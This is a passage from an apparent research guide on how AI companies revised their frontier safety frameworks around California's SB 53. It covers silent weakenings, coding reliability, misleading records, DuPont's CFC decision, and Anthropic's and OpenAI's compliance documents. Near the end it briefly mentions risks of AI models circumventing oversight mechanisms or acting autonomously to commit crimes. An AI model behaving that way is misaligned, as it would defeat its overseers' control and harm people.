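A redline shows every change to a text, so Zhu gave Anthropic's five redlined revisions a hidden-change rate of zero and traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, as a check. On its version-history page, Anthropic describes two updates that it says don't significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marks all five, but Anthropic's prose accounts fail to identify two of them on the strict reading. The redline doesn't show whether those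 two changes strengthened or weakened a commitment, so a reader would still have to compare what the old and new text mean.

Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. That total excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is therefore better read as evidence that companies usually loosened the existing commitments they altered. It does not mean that three-quarters of everything they did to their frameworks was weakening.

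On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Weakenings were also silent more often within seven of the eight revisions, though some of these comparisons rest on few changes, since OpenAI made only two strengthenings and Microsoft and Naver made four each. On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears, at 33 per cent for weakenings and 30 per cent for strengthenings. Companies left out the two kinds of change completely about equally often, but they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely.

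Zhu considers two explanations for this pattern. One is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy", in which specialised staff each see only part of what an organisation does. Changelog writers would then record the changes they had in mind and miss others, whether those weakened or strengthened the policy. The other is decoupling, in which a company displays one policy and practises another. Such a company would describe additions more readily than losses. Zhu thinks decoupling fits the results better, but does not infer intent. The lenient figures weaken the case for decoupling because they show hardly any difference between weakenings and strengthenings.

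Company announcements are a selective source for process tracing. An investigator who relies on them to study how SB 53 changed a company will see too many of the changes that strengthened its policies and too few of those that weakened them, and may credit the law with an improvement that the full text of the policies doesn't show.

### Before and after 1 January 2026

Zhu also split the eight revisions by whether the new version came out before or after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 0.60 in the three earlier revisions (92 of 153 changes) and 0.67 in the five later ones (160 of 239). The lenient rate rose from 0.23 to 0.35. From these figures, companies seem to have become less open about their revisions when California began requiring them to justify material ones.

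Zhu draws no causal conclusion, and the data wouldn't support one. OpenAI appears only before the date, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after it. Of the two companies that appear both before and after, Anthropic's strict rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while DeepMind's fell from 0.75 to 0.48. There are also too few revisions to separate the law's effect from differences between companies or between large and small rewrites.

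SB 53's duty also may not apply to every revision in the later group. Anthropic called the RSP a voluntary framework when it announced version 3.0, which accounts for 86 of the 239 later changes, and it has a separate compliance document for the act. Where the duty applies, a company must explain why it modified its framework, but it can do so without listing each change. A company could therefore comply fully and still have a high silent revision rate. Zhu proposes also requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

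### How reliable the coding is

The biggest weakness of Zhu's study is that no human other than Zhu coded the documents. A Claude model did the first pass, following Zhu's codebook. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model coded everything three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Anthropic makes Claude, and two of the twelve revisions are to Anthropic's own policy, so it would have been useful to add coders from another company.

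Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. The two models that coded the sample reached 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a company had announced, partially announced or omitted a change. The latter two scores are below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff sets for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a vague announcement counted as announcing the change. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 per cent under Zhu's codes.

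The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The evidence for what changed and in which direction is therefore much firmer than the evidence for how openly companies announced the changes.

An investigator who studies one company can avoid some of this trouble by having two people code the commitments by hand, without seeing each other's answers. The earlier version in each of Zhu's pairs contained between 17 and 73 commitments, few enough to code this way.

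### What a missing changelog prevents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks during the research, so Stelling and colleagues could also compare versions.

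They found several places where firm language had become discretionary. Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework says that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" as tests and threat models develop, while version 3.0 says it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 also names three councils that oversee decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". xAI's August 2025 framework dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Each of these changes lowered the company's score on at least one criterion.

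Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons for the changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. DeepMind may have found that naming three councils was impractical, or it may have wanted more freedom to choose who reviews a model, and either reason would produce the same edit. They add that a weaker text does not show that practice became weaker.

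A changelog helps only if it contains the right information. In an updated edition, Stelling and colleagues say Anthropic published extensive reasoning with RSP 3.0, including its reasons for dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally. Zhu studied the same revision and found that 58 of its 86 material changes were "silent" on a strict reading of the term. These descriptions can both be accurate, because Anthropic explained its main decision at length but didn't list everything else that changed. The explanation is evidence of Anthropic's motive for that decision, but not for changes Anthropic didn't mention.

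The two studies would also find different changes. Stelling and colleagues notice a change when it affects one of their 65 criteria, whereas Zhu traces every commitment and so includes changes outside those criteria. When a company completely rewrites a document, it helps to read an independent comparison, such as Williams and Freund's in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, before matching individual clauses. The comparison can show that the company has replaced a whole system of commitments, which might otherwise look like dozens of separate deletions.

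### How records mislead

Companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine cases, most of which only corrected a typo, a link or a name, but Meta's changes were more serious. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework dates from 3 February 2025, and a different file with the same label dates from 28 March. In the later file, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones. Meta had also changed the trigger for withholding a model. An investigator who downloaded the March file would wrongly date both changes to February.

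Withdrawn versions also leave gaps in the record. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions between 19 December 2025 and 24 July 2026, but only the latest was available when Zhu collected the documents. According to its changelog, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories in March. The July text is therefore poor evidence of the tiers Anthropic published in December, two weeks before SB 53 took effect.

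These withdrawals also make it harder to trace commitments that moved. RSP 2.2 contained plans for auditing Anthropic's security programme, including independent checks and testing by outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped them, but Zhu coded them as relocated because the compliance framework says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Someone who read only the RSP would have recorded a removal. Zhu found the passage in the framework's July 2026 text, which came five months after version 3.0. The changelog lists no revision to that section, which suggests that earlier versions also contained the passage, but outsiders can't confirm this without those files.

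A deleted web page may not mean that the company has abandoned a commitment. In March 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed several voluntary commitments from its website. The company had made them with the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour its commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The deletion and Clark's statement both belong in the record as separate entries.

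Researchers can also mistake the date when somebody noticed a change for the date of the change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, and *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reported that the promise was gone. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to the revision of October 2024, seven months earlier. Lovely also had to clarify the article, because the summary on Anthropic's version-history page didn't mention the change but a redline linked from that page discussed it. It is therefore worth reading every account of a change that a company publishes before calling the change silent.

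System cards need the same care with dates and names. An entry should name the model that the company tested, since a product name may cover more than one. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes an update to Google's Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026. Google said that its evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that it had done additional safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, users had a new model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

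Gallagher's article draws on Watchtower, a dashboard on which The Midas Project logs changes to AI companies' policies and what it considers violations of them. Watchtower is useful for finding edits that companies didn't announce. But an entry may record both a change in the text and a judgement about whether the company broke a commitment, and Gallagher argues openly that companies set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. An investigator should therefore return to the original files and code the change again.

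### Laws and rival events on one timeline

Once the versions are in order, the investigator adds the legal dates and the events that each rival explanation depends on. The table does this for DeepMind's framework, using Zhu's dates for the documents.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | DeepMind publishes version 1.0 | Framework |
| May 2024 | Companies promise in Seoul to publish frameworks | Voluntary pledge |
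| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | Law |
| 4 February 2025 | DeepMind publishes version 2.0 | Framework |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris AI summit, the deadline for the Seoul promise | Voluntary pledge |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's new framework lets it adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Competitor |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin | Law |
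| 22 September 2025 | DeepMind publishes version 3.0, which lets it consider risk relative to competitors | Framework |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Law |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Law |
| February 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro | New model |
| 17 April 2026 | DeepMind publishes version 3.1 | Framework |

Newsom signed SB 53 a week after version 3.0 came out, so his signature couldn't have caused it. The pending bill could have, and so could the EU's duties, which had applied for seven weeks. Neither is an obvious source for the new clause on competitors, and SB 53's list of topics contains nothing like it. OpenAI had adopted a related clause five months before, and Stelling and colleagues quote another from Anthropic's policy. DeepMind may have copied one of them or reached the same idea independently, and the dates alone don't show which.

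Adding the Seoul promise to the timeline also changes the likely explanation for events in early 2025. For seven companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI), the earliest framework in Zhu's collection dates from between 3 and 17 February 2025. The Paris deadline fell in the middle of those two weeks and explains the cluster much better than SB 53, which Wiener had introduced only a few weeks earlier. A newly introduced bill gave nobody a reason to publish by then, though on a timeline of laws alone it would seem to have prompted the frameworks.

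A similar cluster formed in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The legal explanation is more plausible this time, since the EU was about to gain its power to impose fines and no voluntary deadline fell in those months. But the companies were also releasing stronger models. In February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" for cybersecurity. To tell whether a deadline or a model prompted a particular revision, the investigator would have to check whether the clauses that changed address a legal requirement or a capability of the new model.

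## Finding out why a company acted: statements, witnesses and internal records

A dated record can show that a company added a clause two weeks before a law required one, but it rarely shows why. The company might have added it because its lawyers insisted, because an engineer had wanted it since 2023, or because an executive thought customers would like it. In Tidewell's case, timing and wording weren't enough to determine whether the company was responding to SB 53 or carrying out an old plan that lawyers had relabelled. To tell those apart, an investigator has to learn who decided what, when and why.

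Blatter describes two ways to establish a motive. An investigator can infer it by combining the company's circumstances and actions with a general theory of how companies behave. If a company would be fined for having no framework, it probably published one partly to avoid the fine. The investigator can also look for "confessions", Blatter's term for explicit statements in which people give their reasons. The term doesn't imply guilt. A confession can cover how the speakers saw their situation, what they wanted and what they expected. "We added the section because of SB 53" covers little of this. It doesn't explain whether the company feared a fine or bad publicity, or whether it would have added the section later anyway.

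Confessions are especially useful when companies act in anticipation of a law, because the supposed cause then comes after its effect. Blatter points out that the real sequence starts with whatever made people expect the law, such as a committee vote. Cases are hardest when acting early prevents the law, because the timeline then contains no law.

Blatter also warns against taking confessions at face value. Interviewees often rationalise, describing a deliberate strategy when they acted with less thought or for other reasons. People who speak during a political fight may be trying to strengthen their bargaining position or legitimacy.

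### When a stated reason is strong evidence

The value of a stated reason as evidence depends on how likely the company would be to give it if it weren't true. Nearly every developer would say that it acted out of concern for safety, so this statement is almost no evidence of its motive. A reason is better evidence if giving it harms the speaker's interests, if it was given before any dispute about motives, or if the audience can check it.

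If Larkfield's head of policy tells a reporter that the company would have skipped its internal-use assessments without SB 53, the admission makes Larkfield look careless. So Larkfield would have little reason to invent it, unless it wanted to persuade legislators that such laws work.

A statement made before a company acts can't be an after-the-fact rationalisation of that action. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred federal rules but had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and decided to back the bill. It can't have written this to justify the compliance framework it published that December and presented as a response to the act. But Anthropic was trying to influence a live debate, so the early date doesn't rule out strategic motives. The endorsement also explains only why Anthropic supported a bill, not why it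 later changed a policy.

Audiences can check facts more easily than intentions. An auditor with access to Larkfield's files could confirm that monthly checks began in spring 2025, but not that the engineers started them out of conscience. It therefore helps to break a stated reason into parts that can be checked. If Larkfield says it "had always planned" the section, for example, someone should be able to produce a dated plan.

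Few statements are early, frank and open to challenge. A private email from 2024 may be early and frank, but nobody outside the company could have challenged it at the time. Sworn testimony can be challenged but usually comes late.

### Why companies overstate or understate a law's effect

A company may overstate a law's influence on its actions in order to look compliant. Citing the statute beside every section of a framework reassures a regulator, even if half the sections predate the bill. A company that opposes further regulation may also blame the law for costs it would have paid anyway.

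A company may also understate a law's influence to look principled. If it sells itself as the careful developer, it won't want customers to think it tests its models only because a statute requires it. When it is fighting a new bill, it may tell legislators that the industry already does voluntarily what the bill would require. Crediting the law can also imply that the company didn't do the work before.

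A company can give different explanations for the same decision in the same month, depending on whom it is addressing. An investigator should collect what it told regulators, customers, investors and its own staff, and give most weight to statements that the audience would not have wanted to hear.

### What each source can show

| Source | What it can show | Who can get it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
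| Official statements | The reason the company wants on record, with a date | Anyone | Lawyers and press staff choose the words for effect |
| Interviews | Who proposed a change, when, and who objected | Researchers and journalists, if staff agree to talk | Rationalisation, poor memory, credit for the speaker's own team |
| Whistleblowers | Gaps between policy and practice, internal disputes | Regulators; the public if the person speaks out | Often in conflict with the employer, and may know only one part of the story |
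| Court disclosure | Emails, drafts and minutes from the time | The opposing lawyers; the public once a document enters the open court record | Each side picks what helps it, and legal advice usually stays secret |
| Securities filings | Which laws and risks the company thinks matter to investors | Anyone, once the filing is public | Lawyers list every risk they can think of |
| Lobbying records | Which bills the company worked on, and when | Anyone, where the law requires disclosure | Little about reasons, and nothing about many informal contacts |
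| Legislative testimony | The company's reasons, sometimes under questioning | Anyone, if the hearing is public | Witnesses prepare their answers to influence legislation |
| Regulators' files | What the company told officials privately | People who request them, subject to exemptions | The company wrote them to satisfy the regulator |

Interviewers need to talk to staff in different jobs because each group knows different parts of what happened. Safety staff can say when a practice began, and policy staff know what the company told legislators. Lawyers know when they first read a provision, but confidentiality normally prevents them from revealing their advice. If all three groups give the same reason, they may be repeating a shared source, such as an all-staff email.

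It's best to ask about events before reasons. A former employee can say who first suggested the section and what the first draft looked like without having a theory about the cause. If an interviewer begins by asking whether SB 53 mattered, most people can think of a way it did.

SB 53 gives some potential witnesses legal protection. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, large developers must set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and they may not retaliate against "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state or federal government if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. It is therefore more likely to produce evidence of what a company did than of why it did it.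 An engineer who reports skipped tests to the state may well qualify, but a policy manager who tells a researcher that the company never cared about SB 53 probably doesn't.

Lawsuits can produce better evidence of motive because each side can demand the other's documents. People writing internal emails usually aren't thinking about a future lawsuit, although staff at large companies know that a court may one day read their messages. If California's Attorney General sued a developer for breaking its own framework, the exhibits might include drafts and lists of gaps that outsiders normally can't see. A damaging line quoted in a complaint is weaker evidence than the full exchange, so the investigator should find the exhibit it came from.

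Lobbying records are most useful for establishing when a company knew something. If Larkfield reported lobbying on SB 53 in spring 2025, it can't claim to have first heard of the bill in September. If that spring's draft contained the provision being studied, the record also helps with the hoop test of whether the company knew of the provision before it acted.

Regulators' files will be less helpful than usual for SB 53, because the law has an exemption from public records requests and its digest is anonymised. Letters that companies sent to officials while the bill was pending may be easier to obtain. The reports that developers publish may also have gaps, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

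### What the 2026 share-offering filings add

In 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, filed to sell shares to the public. A US company does this with a registration statement, Form S-1, which must describe the risks to the business. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it, so it is easier to check than a blog post.

SpaceX told investors that its xAI unit faced regulatory risk from the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). This shows that SpaceX's lawyers thought the laws worth disclosing in May 2026. It is only straw-in-the-wind evidence that any of the laws changed xAI's conduct, because careful lawyers would have listed them whether or not xAI had changed anything.

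The filing also points to a rival explanation for changes at xAI. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), based on a prospectus the agency saw in April, reported that the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into such imagery. If xAI tightened a safeguard that spring, it might have been responding to those investigations rather than to a law on catastrophic risk.

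Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of its 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The difference may mean that Anthropic is more worried, or only that its lawyers are more thorough. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could provoke "sweeping regulatory responses". This risk gives Anthropic reason both to be careful and to want its competitors regulated, so the warning doesn't establish either motive.

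Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company as saying that its position on safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Political pressure can therefore push a developer away from strong commitments as well as towards them. An investigator who finds that Anthropic weakened a promise should consider pressure from hostile officials as a possible cause, alongside competition and the fear of being held to the promise.

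The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls most of the text in such filings repetitious boilerplate, and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one critic's reading, but it is plausible, since investors may not want to hear that a company would give up revenue on principle. thezvi also reports that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. That statement is more useful than a general warning about competitors for testing whether competition explains a company's actions, although investors are likely to welcome it.

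Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June, almost five months before the public version, so a passage that seems to respond to an event in September may have been written before it. Confidential drafts normally become public later, which lets an investigator compare the versions. SpaceX has also amended its filing, and its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) is marked "subject to completion".

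### What inside records added in DuPont's case

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and DuPont pledged to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase them out completely.

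DuPont officials said that they had based the decision to end production on science. One official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the decision. The public timeline fits this account well. That month, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont's senior managers accepted their scientists' recommendation to end production. A Harvard Business School case study treated this as the company's turning point.

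Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, date DuPont's real decision on CFCs to 1986. That June, DuPont's Joe Steed and Mac McFarland modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and the director of an industry alliance also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. The internal assessment recommended capping production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

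Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont made this decision partly for financial reasons. An American ban on most aerosol uses of CFCs in the 1970s had left the company with too much capacity, and CFC prices hadn't risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs remained available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely.

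Bedsole's testimony may therefore be literally true but misleading. Managers had no need to discuss the finances in March 1988 if they had already understood them two years earlier. An investigator with only the public documents would have studied the wrong decision, because the 1988 announcement closely matched the science of that year.

The earlier record also shows how the explanations fit together. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made regulation more likely, and the prospect of regulation made DuPont's existing business less secure. An international agreement could then make the substitutes profitable while also binding DuPont's European competitors. Zaks calls such explanations congruent, so proving that DuPont cared about the science wouldn't disprove that regulation influenced it. A timeline of enacted laws would have missed the strict domestic law that DuPont feared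 in 1986, because that law didn't yet exist.

DuPont's customers also anticipated the rules. An environmental manager at a large electronics company explained why it had switched to other cleaning methods without waiting for DuPont's substitute: "The writing was on the wall." The company preferred to move at its own pace. This statement is a confession in Blatter's sense. It describes what the company expected, which its purchase records alone would not show.

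Maxwell and Briscoe's evidence also has weaknesses. They thank DuPont officials for volunteering their time, and they cite no document for Steed's belief about regulation or for the managers' commercial reasoning. Some of this may be what officials remembered years later, after the policy had succeeded. The admission of a profit motive contradicts the company's testimony, which makes it more believable than another statement about following the science. But an official talking to business researchers might enjoy being thought shrewd, so the admission wasn't strongly against the official's interests.

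Researchers can test parts of a company's account against other sources. DuPont officials denied that expiring patents had influenced them. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, writes that the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, which supports the denial. Smith also found that the same managers stayed in place through the company's earlier changes of strategy, so new management doesn't explain those changes.

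We can't infer DuPont's motives in 1986 from what happened next. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and the electronics industry abandoned one of DuPont's most profitable products faster than expected. The company could have acted for profit and still earned less than it had hoped.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

As with Tidewell's missing contract, failing to find a memo about SB 53 is evidence against the act's influence only if the memo would probably exist and the search would probably find it. The probability of finding nothing is 1 minus the product of the probability that the memo exists and the probability that the search would find it if it does.

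We assume that SB 53 and an earlier plan are equally likely explanations for Larkfield's internal-use section. The probability that someone wrote a compliance memo is 0.9 if the act prompted the section and 0.3 if it didn't, since lawyers sometimes write one anyway. The table shows how much finding no memo lowers the probability that the act prompted the section, for four different searches.

| Search | Chance of finding a memo that exists | Probability that SB 53 was the cause, after finding none |
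|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Court exhibits, with legal advice withheld | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Court exhibits, with the memo open to disclosure | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Full access to the company's files | 0.95 | 0.17 |

In the third search, the probability of finding nothing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.37, if the act was the cause, and 1 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.79, if it wasn't. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.79), or 0.32, that the act was the cause. The second search shows that even a lawsuit may not help if lawyers can withhold the missing document.

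The investigator should look for traces that the company has no reason to hide and no right to withhold, such as a job advertisement, a budget line or a meeting invitation. The investigator should also ask how long the company keeps its messages. If Larkfield deletes chats after ninety days, a gap in the chats from 2025 isn't evidence of anything.

Official filings can omit things that certainly happened. An investor group complained that SpaceX had left out a public post in which Elon Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. If a company can leave out its chief executive's public remarks, an S-1 that mentions no policy dispute is very weak evidence that there was none.

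Missing evidence is more informative when the company would benefit from producing it. If Larkfield insists that it planned the section before Wiener introduced SB 53, it could easily support that claim with a dated draft. The company might have lost the draft, or its lawyers might object to releasing it. But if it has shared other drafts from the same period and can't produce this one, the investigator should consider it less likely that the plan came before the bill.

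## Disclosure: the compliance documents of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document that the company says is meant to satisfy frontier AI laws. These are the easiest real cases to start with because both companies name the laws and date their announcements. Even so, saying that SB 53 made them disclose more involves three separate claims: that the law led each company to publish its document, that it determined when the document was published, and that it determined what the document contained.

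### Why Anthropic has a second framework

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), dated 19 December, opens with the date SB 53 would take effect. Anthropic describes publishing a framework as one of the law's key requirements and then presents its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic has little room here to overstate the law's influence to please a regulator, since a framework for complying with SB 53 couldn't exist without SB 53. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have published a second framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), if California hadn't required one.

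The EU Code is the main rival explanation because it also requires a framework. But signatories send the full text to the AI Office, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies writing such documents, provides for publishing a summary when necessary. The Code's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and in the next four and a half months Anthropic published no compliance framework that Zhu could find. The Code may have led Anthropic to write a private text that it later reused, but it had not led Anthropic to publish one.

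It is also possible that Anthropic planned the separate framework earlier. However, when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and it gave the RSP and its system cards as examples without mentioning a second document. Endorsements rarely announce paperwork, so this is only straw-in-the-wind evidence that Anthropic decided on a separate framework later.

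SB 53 doesn't account for Anthropic's decision not to use the RSP itself. All nine companion documents in Zhu's collection belong to Anthropic or OpenAI. The collection has none from the other ten companies, although SB 53 probably covers several of them. Anthropic said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and describe what best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. It didn't mention wanting to limit which commitments California can enforce, and only an internal record could show whether that influenced the decision.

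### The December date

Anthropic published 81 days after Newsom signed the act and 13 days before it took effect. If there had been no deadline and Anthropic had been equally likely to publish on any day in the year after the signature, the chance of publishing in the last two weeks before 1 January would have been 14/365, or about 4 per cent. A company working to the deadline might easily have had a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Publication in that window is therefore about thirteen times as probable if the deadline mattered.

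Companies often finish pending work before the holidays, which would make the ratio smaller. But the post also mentions the deadline in its first sentence, and no other event in the timeline explains the date as well. SB 53 very probably determined when the framework was published.

### What was already in Anthropic's policies

Anthropic described the contents more modestly, saying that much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". A company that wants to look principled has a reason to say this, so the claim needs checking against the documents.

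The framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, supports Anthropic's account of the threshold for automated AI research. Version 2, of 24 July 2026, revised that threshold "to align with updates" to RSP version 3.4, which Anthropic had published sixteen days earlier. The June version also changed terminology to match RSP versions 3.1 and 3.2. In both cases, Anthropic changed its voluntary policy before its legal document. If the substance came from SB 53, we would expect at least some changes to appear in the legal document first.

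The compliance framework also covers cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, which have no counterpart among the RSP's thresholds. Those thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, according to a page Anthropic last updated on 23 July 2026. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which may well be why the framework covers them. The EU Code would also explain their inclusion.

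This doesn't show that Anthropic began testing for these risks because of a law. On the same page, Anthropic says it also studies cybersecurity outside the RSP's thresholds.

The thirty-day rule for justifying revisions is easier to attribute, since it follows SB 53 almost word for word. The EU Code requires the accompanying changelog, so Anthropic probably wrote the clause to satisfy both.

The best evidence about what SB 53 added would be the December text, which Anthropic has withdrawn.

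### What OpenAI relied on from January to May

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish such a framework. Whether the act determined this timing therefore depends on what OpenAI was using in the meantime.

The announcement doesn't say. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California act, without naming a predecessor. It schedules the first annual review within 12 months of the laws' effective dates, rather than of its own publication. That suggests OpenAI considered itself bound from January, though a lawyer might have chosen the dates for simplicity.

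The Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's legal framework. OpenAI had last published a new version in April 2025, and Zhu found no other OpenAI framework before 28 May. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* applied the Preparedness Framework to a new model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI would have applied its usual policy to a release either way.

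That month, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments and said that California law now made them binding (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about the wording of the Preparedness Framework. The accusation shows which document the group thought the law covered, but not which one OpenAI had chosen for compliance.

| What OpenAI relied on | How likely it is | What it would mean for the May date |
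|---|---|---|
| The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had designated as its SB 53 framework | Most likely | OpenAI met the January deadline with an existing text, so something else explains why it published in May |
| The Preparedness Framework, without any formal designation | Possible | The new document may be a late repair, and SB 53 may have caused it without determining the date |
| Another published framework | Unlikely, since Zhu found none | The May document is a replacement, and the original might have met the deadline |

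An archived copy of OpenAI's website from early January could settle whether OpenAI had publicly designated the Preparedness Framework as its SB 53 framework. SB 53 requires a company to publish its framework, so a designation should have been public. An internal email calling the Preparedness Framework "our SB 53 framework" would show what OpenAI's lawyers believed, but not that OpenAI had told the public.

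### Why OpenAI published in May

On any of these readings, the claim that SB 53's January deadline made OpenAI publish this document on this date fails a hoop test, because a company working to that deadline would not finish 147 days late. Events closer to May are better candidates for explaining the timing.

OpenAI published its framework 66 days before the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine companies under the AI Act, on 2 August 2026. The framework is also the public summary of a fuller one that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code, so preparation for EU enforcement could explain the publication date. If so, the fuller text may be older than the public one, and its date would be better evidence of when OpenAI responded to the Code.

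The February accusation may also have prompted the new framework. OpenAI may have realised that any loose or ambitious sentence in the Preparedness Framework could become the basis for a lawsuit, and written a more cautious text for the state to enforce. The new framework does leave OpenAI considerable room, since it promises "appropriate" safeguards and says that OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts. But these phrases would be normal in a public summary too, so they hardly favour one explanation over the other. A draft from before February would be strong evidence that the accusation did not prompt it.

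The accusation also partly overlaps with SB 53 as an explanation, because it had legal force only through the act's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks. If the accusation led OpenAI to write a separate document out of fear of enforcement, SB 53 still caused the document, but not through the January deadline.

### Which law supplied OpenAI's wording

OpenAI says it designed the framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several frontier AI laws. The wording supports this, and different passages point to different laws.

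| Passage in OpenAI's framework | Closest source |
|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material" risks, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, although OpenAI mentions deaths and not serious injuries |
| Autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | SB 53, which lists the same four crimes |
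| Internal use, "in some cases", for risks from models "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | SB 53's provision on internal use |
| A decision every six months on whether to update the report on the most capable models, with an exception if a stronger model is due within a month | EU Code |
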